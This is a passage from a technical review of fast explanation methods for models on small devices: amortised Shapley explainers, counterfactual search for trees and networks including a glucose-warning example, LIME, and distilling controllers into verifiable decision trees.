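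The image version would be a poor fit for a microcontroller. Its explainer is a second ResNet-50 with a different final layer, so it roughly doubles memory and computation.

FastSHAP looks more practical for a device with a few dozen inputs. For the heart monitor, a network with 40 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 40 outputs would have about 27,000 parameters, or 27 KB at one byte each. At ten clock cycles per multiplication, the ESP32 would run it in about 1.1 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 0.3–1.4 seconds for TreeSHAP.

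Nobody has tested whether such a small network would be accurate enough. The classifier is a tree ensemble, whose output and Shapley values jump at thresholds, and a small network tends to smooth out jumps. The network's errors would probably be largest for heartbeats near a threshold, where a slight change can also alter the decision.

### Learning from noisy labels

FastSHAP's loss function lets the network train without known Shapley values. Covert and colleagues found that ordinary regression also works, even if the training labels are crude estimates from a few samples, as long as the estimates are right on average.

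The toy alarm shows why. A label from a single random order gives *no weak pulse* either 48 points or 0, which average out at the true 16. If the network predicts *p*, its expected squared error is

> (p − 16)² + 512

The 512 is the variance of the labels. It doesn't depend on *p*, so this random noise slows learning but leaves the best prediction at 16. If a faulty estimator added 5 points to every label, the best prediction would become 21, and more data would not correct this bias.

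Covert and colleagues prove a bound on how fast a linear model learns. The model's excess error scales with the label variance divided by the number of training steps, so if noise dominates, doubling the variance requires about twice as many steps to reach the same error. They expect the same general pattern in neural networks.

Their main test used Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, again with 196 regions. They made one label per training picture with KernelSHAP and compared the trained network's output with estimates from a million samples. Even with 512 samples per label, the network was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Overall, its error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000–40,000 samples per picture. Labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a substantial bias, gave poor results, as the theory predicts.

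In a separate comparison, both approaches used the same total computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per picture, while the amortised approach used 2,257 and put the remaining computation into training. The amortised approach had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 pictures. Its accuracy was also similar to FastSHAP's when those two methods used equal computation.

For the heart monitor, a server could use TreeSHAP to produce noise-free labels. For other models, Covert and colleagues warn that the computation needed to reach a given label accuracy is hard to predict.

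### When training pays for itself

An amortised explainer saves computation overall only if it produces enough explanations to repay its training:

> break-even number = training time / (time per slow explanation − time per fast explanation)

Training FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 took 694 minutes. It then explains 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with 454 minutes for KernelSHAP, so its total time, including training, is lower after about 1,530 images. Grad-CAM takes 0.38 minutes per 1,000 images, so FastSHAP's total time drops below Grad-CAM's only after about two million images.

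In *LightningSHAP*, Napolitano and Cagliero (2026) give figures for a similar calculation on census data with 12 features. They explained a small neural network on a workstation with an NVIDIA A6000 graphics chip. The model outputs a probability, and the error is the distance between the estimated and exact attributions. The last column is calculated from their times.

| Method | Training | Time per 1,000 explanations | Error | FastSHAP breaks even after |
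|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | none | 66.5 s | 0 | 26,000 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | none | 6.16 s | 0.003 | 281,000 |
| GradientSHAP | none | 0.04 s | 0.045 | 78 million |
| FastSHAP | 1,723 s | 0.018 s | 0.087 | – |
| LightningSHAP | 911 s | 0.002 s | 0.048 | – |

FastSHAP isn't worth training here. Exact values take only 66 milliseconds each, and GradientSHAP, the method that explained the cold store's predictions, has about half of FastSHAP's error and needs no training. GradientSHAP was also closer to the reference on eight of the study's ten tabular datasets. GradientSHAP's time in the table looks too short for a method that computes 200 gradients per explanation by default, but even if the true time were a hundred times longer, FastSHAP would have to produce about 430,000 explanations before the time it saved made up for its training time.

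Part of FastSHAP's error may come from a difference in how missing features are handled. Its missing-feature model accounts for correlations between features, while KernelSHAP in this study ignored them and filled in missing features from reference examples. If the exact values were computed KernelSHAP's way, even a perfectly trained FastSHAP would not match them.

A manufacturer can train the explainer once and copy it to thousands of devices, which makes the break-even number of explanations easier to reach. Latency also matters. If sampling takes 17 seconds and the alarm allows only one second, an amortised explainer may be worth training even for a few hundred explanations.

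The calculation starts again whenever the model changes, because the explainer must be retrained to describe the new model. LightningSHAP aims to shorten this retraining by using one network as both the missing-feature model and the explainer, which FastSHAP trains one after the other. This cut training time by 25–61% on eight of the ten tabular datasets and increased it by about half on the two smallest.

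Napolitano and Cagliero also simulated a network-attack detector that gets a new model and a matching explainer every day. LightningSHAP needed up to 70% less total computation than FastSHAP, but its error was 11–14 times that of a method that samples random orders of features. Sampling would be the better choice for a gateway that explains only a few hundred alerts a day.

### Models that add up their own explanations

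A model doesn't need a separate explainer if its prediction is itself a sum of attributions. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model, called ViaSHAP. For each class, the network outputs one number per feature and adds these numbers to get the class's score. Its training loss combines the usual penalty for wrong predictions with a FastSHAP-style penalty that uses the model's own scores instead of a separate model's.

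On 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as XGBoost and random forests. This version uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Alkhatib and colleagues also trained FastSHAP to explain the ViaSHAP models. ViaSHAP's own values were closer than FastSHAP's to converged KernelSHAP estimates on 21 of the 25 datasets, as measured by R². An R² of 0 means the values are no more accurate than giving every feature the same average value.

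The largest speedup was on Indian Pines, a dataset with 220 features, but the Shapley values there were some of the least accurate. KernelSHAP took 43,125 seconds to produce 1,000 explanations and ViaSHAP took 0.0023 seconds on a V100 GPU, with an R² of only 0.33 for ViaSHAP.

Alkhatib and colleagues also offer a proof that an ideally trained ViaSHAP gives exact Shapley values, but the proof assumes that the Shapley penalty reaches zero, which can happen only if features don't interact. For the toy alarm, the exact values leave a mean squared error of 1,270. Training could also reduce the penalty by making the model's features interact less, which would make the model easier to explain but might make it less accurate. In the experiments, a stronger penalty gave more accurate attributions without hurting predictions, until it became so strong that the model failed to learn.

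The larger obstacle on a microcontroller is network size, because small conventional networks with two hidden layers were not accurate enough when used as ViaSHAP models. The method also relies on gradients, so using it in the heart monitor would mean replacing the monitor's decision trees.

Attributions can add up to the prediction without being Shapley values. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests this with ShapPFN, a pretrained network that outputs both predictions and Shapley value estimates for new tables of data. On six datasets, its estimates had an average R² of 0.96 against KernelSHAP when training included a Shapley penalty, and 0.16 when the same architecture was trained without it. The version trained with the penalty took 0.04 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds for KernelSHAP.

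FastSHAP's benefit is smaller when the original model takes little compute to run, as models on small chips usually do. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from a table of inputs and predictions without calling the model. It was more than ten times as fast as SHAP for a forest of 500 trees, but slower than SHAP for a small neural network. Sampling methods are also improving, with new estimators such as *ShapleyOG* (2026). *OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends amortised explainers to networks whose inputs are whole functions, such as a temperature field.

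### Errors that an average hides

The results so far are mostly averages, but a nurse or an operator sees one explanation at a time. On MC1, a dataset with 38 features and 994 test cases, Alkhatib and colleagues report an average R² of −0.02 for FastSHAP, with a standard deviation of 9.96. R² can't exceed 1, so a spread this large requires at least one extremely low score. For example, one explanation scoring about −314, with the other 993 averaging 0.29, would produce these figures. R² can fall this far when the true attributions are nearly equal, so the absolute error may be modest, but the average alone doesn't show that such cases exist.

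FastSHAP is especially prone to large errors on rare inputs because its training weights each input by its frequency. Suppose one heartbeat in a thousand shows a rare arrhythmia, and the explainer's error on those beats is ten times its usual size. The squared error on them is then a hundred times as large, but it raises the overall average by only about 10%. A developer could easily miss this increase, even though the rare beats are the ones that set off alarms. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover kinds of input that never appeared in training.

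An important advantage of sampling is that the spread of the samples gives an estimate of the error on that particular input, and drawing more samples reduces the error. A trained explainer gives no such estimate, and running it again on the same input produces the same answer.

Checking the sum won't reveal most errors either, because the sum correction guarantees the right total for any output. If the network wrongly assigned 16 points to the drop, 31 to stillness and 43 to the missing weak pulse, the total would still be 90. The gap before correction is more informative because a large one suggests errors, though a small one is little evidence that the values are right.

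### Checking against slower estimates

A developer can recompute a random sample of FastSHAP's explanations on a server with a slower method, such as KernelSHAP, and count how many differ too much. If all 300 explanations in a sample pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of explanations would fail. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 explanations, all of which must pass. KernelSHAP takes 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so recomputing 3,000 explanations would take roughly 23 hours on a V100.

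A random sample of heartbeats would contain very few rare arrhythmias, so alarms and rare conditions each need their own sample. The slow method must treat missing features the same way as the explainer, or the measured error will include a difference in definition as well as approximation error. Every model update requires a new explainer and a new test. Until both are complete, the device should withhold its explanations or use a slower method.

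*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact Shapley values for neural networks, which makes it a stricter reference than a slow estimate. An auditor could use these bounds to show that an explanation is wrong without relying on the slow estimate having converged.

Offline tests can't identify which explanations will be bad on the device. *Selective Explanations* (2024) tries to predict which inputs will get a poor amortised explanation. For those inputs, it uses extra model calls to estimate the explanation by sampling, then combines that estimate with the network's output. In tests on language models and classifiers for tabular data, this improved the worst explanations.

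The inputs that need the extra calls are likely to be unusual. At 8.1 milliseconds per call, 100 extra calls would add 0.8 seconds to the heart monitor's explanation. The designer must allow for that delay in the deadline, or have the device raise the alarm without giving a reason.

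## Counterfactual explanations under a deadline

FastSHAP's errors are hard to detect on the device. A counterfactual explanation is easier to check because it proposes a changed input, and the device can run its model on that input to see whether the output changes.

A counterfactual is usually defined as the nearest input that gets a different output, with limits on what may change and on what counts as realistic. For example, a patient can't change their age, and no meal contains −10 grams of carbohydrate. In the lost-pulse example, reversing any one of the three inputs would silence the alarm, including the missing weak pulse, whose effect is easy to misjudge from its Shapley value.

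### A glucose warning

Counterfactuals are most useful when somebody can still act on them. Suppose an app predicts a diabetic person's highest blood glucose after a meal, in mg/dL, with this invented formula:

> peak = glucose before the meal + 3 × grams of carbohydrate − 30 × units of insulin

The app warns if the predicted peak is above 180. Someone with a glucose of 150 who plans to eat 60 grams and inject 4 units has a predicted peak of 210, so the app warns them. Any one of three changes would bring the peak down to 180.

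| Proposed change | Size of change | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Eat 50 g instead of 60 g | 10 g | 0.67 |
| Inject 5 units instead of 4 | 1 unit | 0.50 |
| Wait until glucose falls to 120 | 30 mg/dL | 1.50 |

Comparing changes in grams and units requires a common scale. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. With the table's assumed deviations of 15 g, 2 units and 20 mg/dL, the extra insulin is the nearest change. If the deviation for insulin were only 1 unit, the smaller meal would be nearest. A statistic about the dataset can therefore determine whether the app proposes less food or more of a drug that is dangerous in excess, a choice that should involve a clinician.

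The changes also take different amounts of time. An injection takes about a minute, but waiting for glucose to fall by 30 mg/dL could delay the meal considerably.

### Why the search time is hard to predict

Wachter and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem:

> find the x′ that minimises λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the desired output. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

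With a target of 180 mg/dL, the solution for the glucose warning changes only the insulin and leaves the peak 1/(120λ) mg/dL too high. That gap is 8.3 mg/dL when λ is 0.001 and 0.83 mg/dL when λ is 0.01. It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so a designer would aim slightly below 180. Adding up absolute changes favours changing a single input. Adding up squared changes would spread the adjustment across several inputs, proposing 3.4 g less food, 0.6 units more insulin and a wait for glucose to fall by 2 mg/dL.

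This formula is simple enough to solve by hand. For a neural network, the program improves an initial guess step by step using gradients, and nobody knows in advance how many steps it will need. It can also get stuck at a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues restart it from several random points and keep the best result.

Capping the number of steps limits the delay, but some searches then end without a valid answer. In *CounterNet*, Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021) ran this method with a limit of 1,000 steps. It took 1.3–1.7 seconds per input on a 16-core server in the main tests, and on census data 24% of its proposals failed to change the prediction. For the fall detector from the first section, 1,000 steps would take at least 19 seconds even on its fastest board. Another method in the same comparison averaged 2.7 milliseconds on one dataset and 568 milliseconds on another.

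### Searching the leaves of a tree

Decision trees have no useful gradients because their outputs jump at thresholds. But a tree has a limited number of leaves, so a program can check them all. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) shows that finding the best change within each leaf and taking the smallest of these changes gives the exact answer.

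Suppose the app uses a small tree instead of the formula:

- at most 50 g: no warning
- over 50 g, with at least 5 units: no warning
- over 50 g, under 5 units, glucose at most 120: no warning
- over 50 g, under 5 units, glucose over 120: warning

The search, which *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) also outlines, goes as follows.

1. List the leaves with the desired output. Here there are three.
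2. Collect the limits that the tests on each path impose. The second leaf requires more than 50 g and at least 5 units.
3. Move any feature outside its limits to the nearest allowed value and leave the others alone. For the second leaf, the meal already fits and insulin rises from 4 to 5.
4. Compute the distance to each leaf. The results are 0.67, 0.50 and 1.50, as in the table.
5. Discard any leaf that requires a forbidden change, and keep the nearest of the rest.

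If the person has recently injected insulin and the app therefore forbids a larger dose, the answer becomes a 50 g meal.

The longest possible search time is known in advance. Searching a tree the size of one of the heart monitor's, with 38 leaves and up to 11 tests per path, takes at most 418 comparisons. Even at 50 clock cycles per comparison, the search would take the ESP32 less than a tenth of a millisecond.

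*Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) shortens the search by first trying the leaves that the fewest branches separate from the input's own leaf. This order can differ from the order of distance. In the glucose tree, the method would first try the leaf that requires waiting, which is the farthest of the three.

Counterfactuals are much harder to find for tree ensembles. Each region where the output is constant is an overlap of one leaf from every tree. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) reports more than a million such regions with just a handful of trees, and the heart monitor has 1,450 trees.

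*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) does most of the computation in advance. It merges the trees into one set of labelled boxes and builds an index that can rule out whole groups of distant boxes at once. The table compares this method with others on forests of 100 trees, each up to five tests deep. The ranges cover five datasets, and the last column gives the average distance as a multiple of the smallest possible distance.

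| Method | Preparation | Time per counterfactual | No valid answer | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation for each input | 3–14 s | 0.6–43 s | 0% | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual maps | 0.2–557 s | 1.4–45 ms | 0% | 1.0 |
| Search of regions that contain training data | 2–33 s | 0.5–24 ms | 0% | 1.1–3.4 |
| Feature Tweaking, which alters one tree's path at a time | none | 56–732 ms | 41–93% | 1.0–3.2 |

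The times come from server processors with 64 GB of memory. Preparation took nearly two hours for one forest of 1,000 deeper trees. A version that stopped after a million boxes cut this to three minutes and still found the nearest counterfactual in every test. With ten features and two four-byte limits per feature, a million boxes would occupy about 80 MB, which would fit in memory on a Raspberry Pi but not on a microcontroller.

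### CounterNet

The other fast method is to train a network to output counterfactuals directly. CounterNet does this, as FastSHAP does for Shapley values, but CounterNet trains the predictor and the explainer together. An encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a predictor turns that list into a probability. A generator takes the list and the predictor's internal values and outputs a changed input x′.

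The training loss has three parts:

- **Prediction:** (true label − prediction for x)²
- **Validity:** [ prediction for x − (1 − prediction for x′) ]²
- **Distance:** (x − x′)²

If the predictor gives the original input a 0.9 probability of high glucose, the validity loss reaches zero when the probability for the counterfactual x′ is 0.1. At 0.4 the prediction has already flipped, but the loss is still 0.09. Training therefore pushes counterfactuals for confident predictions well past the threshold, which leaves a safety margin but makes the change larger than needed to flip the prediction.

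Each training step makes two updates. The first uses only the prediction loss. For the second, the program passes x′ back through the encoder and predictor, computes the other two losses and adjusts only the generator. Without this separation, the prediction and validity losses push the network's weights in opposite directions. Training could also make the predictor so sensitive that tiny changes in the input flip its prediction. When Guo and colleagues combined the updates, validity on the census data fell from 100% to 64%.

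The table gives the main results from the later version of *CounterNet*, with results for Wachter and colleagues' method in brackets. Validity is the share of proposed changes that flip the prediction. Distance is the average change per feature, where 1 is the full range of a numerical feature.

| Dataset | Validity | Distance | Time per counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 100% (76%) | 0.196 (0.202) | 0.64 ms (1,432 ms) |
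| Credit (missed payments) | 100% (92%) | 0.132 (0.123) | 0.39 ms (1,358 ms) |
| HELOC (home credit) | 100% (100%) | 0.125 (0.154) | 0.44 ms (1,340 ms) |
| OULAD (student dropout) | 100% (100%) | 0.075 (0.101) | 0.79 ms (1,706 ms) |

CounterNet's predictive accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary network's. But its counterfactuals change many features, on average about 21 of the 23 in the Credit data, which is too many for anyone to read and act on during an alarm.

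Counterfactual explanations can also propose changes that aren't sensible. In one published example, the model would predict an income above $50,000 if a person had a doctorate instead of a high-school education and worked 33.5 hours a week instead of 48. These changes flip the prediction, but they are poor advice for someone who needs more money soon.

A manufacturer that does not want to retrain an approved model can freeze the predictor and train only the generator. With the predictor frozen, validity stayed at 99% or more, but the changes to the input grew on all four datasets, from 0.132 to 0.247 on Credit.

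### GlyTwin and 130 past meals

GlyTwin is a research system that proposes changes to prevent high glucose after meals in people with type 1 diabetes (Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues, 2025). It can propose changing the carbohydrate in the meal, the insulin dose, the time between insulin and meal, and the glucose level at which the person starts eating.

1. Change each of the four by one step (5 g, half a unit, 5 minutes or 10 mg/dL) and record how the predicted probability of normal glucose changes.
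2. Add weights for the preferences of the patient and the physician.
3. Move the highest-scoring feature one step in the helpful direction, within limits set for that patient.
4. Repeat until the probability of normal glucose reaches 60%, for at most 400 rounds.

The data came from 50 patients of the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, who all used the same models of insulin pump and glucose sensor for about 26 days each. The data included 2,672 usable meals. The neural network classified 83% of test meals correctly. Arefeen and colleagues then generated proposals for 130 past meals that had led to high glucose.

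No patient followed any of GlyTwin's proposals. A separate model predicted that 85.8% of them would have prevented high glucose, but that model is right only 80% of the time. A comparison with the most similar past meals gave 87.3%. The strongest evidence is a 90% success rate in a simulator that models how the body absorbs food and insulin. DiCE, an existing general-purpose method, scored 85.2%, 83.1% and 86.2% on the same three tests. For the 27 meals of patients aged 40–47, the separate model predicted success for only 48% of GlyTwin's proposals, far below the overall 85.8%.

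In 23 of the 130 cases, GlyTwin proposed taking insulin later, although late insulin is a common cause of high glucose after meals. Arefeen and colleagues suspect that the delay was a way to avoid overlapping doses, but they aren't sure. The network may instead have learned a correlation from the records. A version that could only move insulin earlier did equally well with the separate model and slightly worse in the simulator, at 86.9%.

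The records also lacked meal times, so Arefeen and colleagues placed each meal 72 minutes before the glucose peak. An app that warns people before they eat can't do this, because the peak hasn't happened yet. It would need the user to enter the meal.

The biggest safety gap is low glucose, which can be an emergency. The network sorts meals only into high and normal, so a dose that caused a dangerous low could still count as a success. GlyTwin also ignores insulin still active from earlier doses. Arefeen and colleagues plan a review by clinicians, then a supervised pilot and a controlled trial.

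### Estimated times on a chip

There seem to be no published timings of counterfactual methods on microcontrollers or single-board computers. Dehghani and colleagues' study of skin photographs is among the closest work, but it covers only heatmaps.

CounterNet's main networks have roughly 4,500 to 57,000 weights, which would take up 4.5–57 KB of memory at one byte each. If each multiplication takes ten clock cycles, the ESP32 would need about 0.2–2.4 milliseconds to produce both a prediction and a counterfactual.

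GlyTwin took an average of 5.2 seconds per proposal on a server with a graphics chip. In one test with larger steps, the mean was 1.43 seconds and the standard deviation 3.12, so a few searches must have taken far longer than the rest. Yet 400 rounds of about five predictions require about 2,000 runs of a network with some 3,300 weights, which would take about 0.3 seconds on the ESP32 by the same estimate. Most of the server's time was therefore probably software overhead, and a compact program might meet a one-second deadline even in the worst case.

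### Checking a counterfactual

The basic check on a counterfactual is to run the model once more with the proposed change, which takes 8.1 milliseconds on the heart monitor. If the output doesn't flip, the device should withhold the counterfactual.

The device must run this check on the exact values it will display. Suppose it rounds the three-part glucose proposal to 3 g less food, half a unit more insulin and a wait for glucose to fall by 2 mg/dL. The predicted peak is then 184 mg/dL, so the warning would remain. Guo and colleagues tested a similar simplification on breast-tumour data by dropping small changes. Validity fell from 100% to 94% for CounterNet and from 100% to 70% for Wachter and colleagues' method.

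Compression can cause the same failure. Counterfactuals tend to lie close to the threshold, where a small difference between two copies of a model can change the result. If compression changed the 30 in the glucose formula to 29.5, the proposal to inject 5 units would give a peak of 182.5 and fail. The device should therefore check every proposal with the compressed model that raised the warning. Guo, Jia and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust counterfactual Explanations via an End-to-End Training Approach* that a later model update can have the same effect.

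A safety margin makes proposals more likely to be accepted by a separate model, but it requires a larger change. When Arefeen and colleagues raised GlyTwin's required probability from 50% to 75%, the share of proposals that the separate model accepted reached 90.4%, but the search needed more rounds.

Counterfactuals need a separate check for realism. When Wachter and colleagues used a poorly scaled distance, one of their counterfactuals changed a student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. Limits on each feature prevent such values but not unrealistic combinations. For images, the nearest counterfactual may be a change too faint to see, because the same optimisation produces the adversarial examples used to fool image classifiers. Counterfactuals are therefore better suited to a few named measurements than to raw signals.

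None of these checks shows that the change would help the patient. The model may link larger doses to better outcomes because careful patients take larger doses, and a second prediction would repeat that mistake. Only a trial in which people follow the proposals can test whether they help.

### Do people understand them?

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any evaluation with users.

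The available comparison of counterfactuals with attributions favours attributions, but only on perceived understanding. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than people who saw feature-based ones (p = 0.015).

Other studies measure preferences. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) had 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, compare counterfactual with causal explanations of smart-home behaviour. In a scene where the user could not change anything relevant, the two explanations differed only in wording. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also collected opinions, in the form of ratings of qualities such as satisfaction.

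People don't always want the nearest counterfactual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 online workers preferred the nearest option in only 64% of cases. A model of how users choose between changes predicted their preferences 84% of the time. For a glucose app, this supports asking users in advance whether they would rather eat less or wait.

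A single counterfactual also reveals little about the rest of the model. Someone who learns that 5 units would have prevented the warning doesn't know whether 4.5 would have been enough, or how much would be too much. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* studies counterfactuals that give lower and upper bounds for each feature. For insulin, the upper bound matters most, and a model that can't predict low glucose can't supply it.

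## Decision trees that imitate a controller

People can learn more from a surrogate model than from a single counterfactual, because they can use the surrogate to work out many predictions themselves. A surrogate can be local, imitating the original model only near one input, or global, like the two-part rule for the toy alarm.

A local surrogate needs new model calls for every explanation, whereas a developer can fit a global surrogate once on a server. The device then only has to look up the answer.

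### LIME fits a line near one input

The best-known local surrogate is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of a picture.
2. Make altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
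3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. A width setting controls how fast it shrinks.
5. Choose a few parts and fit a linear formula to the model's outputs, counting errors on nearby copies most. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

> sum over copies z of: weight(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

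where f is the model and g may use only a limited number of parts.

The toy alarm has eight possible copies. If all eight count equally, the best fit gives 39 points to the drop, 27 to stillness and 12 to the missing weak pulse. With a very narrow width, only the original and the three copies with a single change count, and the values become 90, 78 and 48. The narrow fit correctly predicts that finding a weak pulse would lower the score from 94 to 46. But it also predicts a score of −74 without the drop and the stillness, when the true score is 4.

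Random copies add a second source of variation. Suppose all copies count equally, but one run misses the copy with a moving wrist, a drop and no weak pulse. The fit then gives about 49, 17 and 22, so stillness falls from second place to last. LIME would rarely miss one of only eight copies, but the heart monitor's 40 features have about a trillion combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get low weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A device could run LIME twice and compare the results, which would double the computation.

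LIME is already slow. With 5,000 copies, it took just under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for one by a large image network. At 8.1 milliseconds per prediction, the heart monitor's chip would need about 40 seconds for 5,000 predictions.

### How VIPER teaches a tree

Global surrogates are especially useful for controllers, which may act 50 times a second, too fast for anyone to read an explanation of each action. An engineer can inspect a global surrogate before the machine runs or after an accident.

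Many neural controllers learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to earn more reward. A standard exercise is cart-pole, where the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Its four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning.

A controller is harder to imitate than a classifier because its actions determine its next inputs. After one small mistake by the imitator, the pole may tilt in a way it never did under the original controller. The imitator has no examples of that situation, so it is likely to make another mistake.

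*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method in which a decision tree learns from a trained neural network.

1. Let the teacher control the machine, and record each state with the action the teacher chose.
2. Give each state a weight, equal to the value of the teacher's action minus the value of the worst action. An action's value is the total reward to expect if the controller takes it and the teacher then takes over.
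3. Draw a training set from the recorded states, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Train a decision tree on this set.
5. Let the tree control the machine, record the states it reaches, and label them with what the teacher would have done.
6. Add these to the earlier records and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in a separate test.

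Suppose the pole is nearly upright, and pushing left is worth 100 points and pushing right 99. The weight is the difference, 1, because a mistake hardly matters. If the pole is about to fall, the values might be 90 and 5, for a weight of 85. The second state then appears 85 times as often in the tree's training data, so the tree uses more of its limited number of branches to choose the right action there.

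DAGGER, an earlier method, also retrains on states the imitator reaches but treats all mistakes alike. Its tree needed 7,967 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, while VIPER's needed 769.

Calculating the weights requires a teacher that estimates the value of each action, and many teachers don't. For those teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the teacher's two highest action scores. Both substitutes measure how strongly the teacher prefers an action, which may differ from how serious a mistake would be.

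### Scores and proofs

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. The cart-pole tree has one test and two leaves, so it is easy to read. The robot's tree has nearly 4,900 leaves and still scores 4% less than the network.

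Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. The leaves divide all possible states into regions with a simple rule for each, and a solver can check every starting state in a region at once. They proved or measured four properties:

- **Simplified Pong never ends in a loss.** The solver first found a counterexample, in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle oscillates and misses it. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed this, as did a slightly longer paddle. The proof then went through in under five seconds.
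- **The pole stays up for ten steps.** This proof took 1.5 seconds and used a linear approximation of the physics.
- **The pole returns to upright after a small disturbance.** The original tree failed this test despite its perfect score. A tree with a different teacher passed, for states within 0.03 of the balanced position on all four measurements.
- **A small change in the input doesn't change the action.** For Atari Pong, finding the smallest change that would alter the action took under 2.9 seconds per state. This is the same leaf-by-leaf search that finds counterfactuals in a single tree. A verifier for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

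Ten steps of cart-pole last only a fifth of a second in the standard simulation. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 steps. Its verifier starts with a box containing every permitted starting state, cuts it wherever the tree changes its action, and moves each piece forward one step at a time. The pieces always cover slightly more than the states the system can reach, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

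None of the 21 cart-pole trees made with VIPER passed. For 20 of them, actual starting states were found from which the controller failed. One tree with a near-perfect average score failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure.

König and colleagues then used failures to improve trees trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. They traced each failure back several steps and retrained the tree from there. On the cart-pole task, the average number of proven safe steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The method did better on a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley. In that task, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably succeeds from every permitted start, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining ignored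 the failures. Each cart-pole check took about three minutes on a server GPU, so the checks should be run during development rather than on the device.

### Why 98% agreement can be worthless

Developers often measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of all cases in which it agrees with the model. Suppose the model raises an alarm in 200 of 10,000 cases, or 2%.

| Surrogate | Model's alarms it also raises | Extra alarms | Overall agreement |
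|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 of 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Raises alarms readily | 190 of 200 | 300 | 96.9% |

The first surrogate agrees with the model more often, but it can't explain a single alarm. A developer should therefore separately report agreement on the model's alarms, which is 0% for the first surrogate and 95% for the second. The share of the surrogate's alarms that the model also raises is worth reporting too, since it is only 39% for the second surrogate. Measuring agreement on alarms takes more data, because a random test set would need about 15,000 cases to include 300 alarms.

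An imitator can agree with its teacher, the controller it copies, almost everywhere and still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case, a corridor with a large prize down a turning near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the turning. An imitator that always walks left agrees with the teacher almost everywhere but misses the turning and wins nothing, while one that always walks right wins nearly as much as the teacher despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

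A high agreement rate between a tree and the controller it imitates can be hard to interpret. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained trees to imitate networks that steer five simulated drones on a 20 × 20 grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Over a 200-step flight, the remaining 2.1% is about four different actions per drone.

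Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit on the network's collision risk, which is the tree's risk plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate:

> 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit is useless, as they acknowledge. They also report that only 7% of the disagreements happened when drones were close to colliding. How often the tree disagrees with the network at such moments also depends on how common they are. If they make up 7% of all states, the tree disagrees in about 2% of them. If they make up 1%, it disagrees in about 15%. A direct comparison of outcomes is better evidence. The estimated risk of a collision during a flight was 0.3% for the trees, and drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of simulated flights.

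### Letting the tree take control

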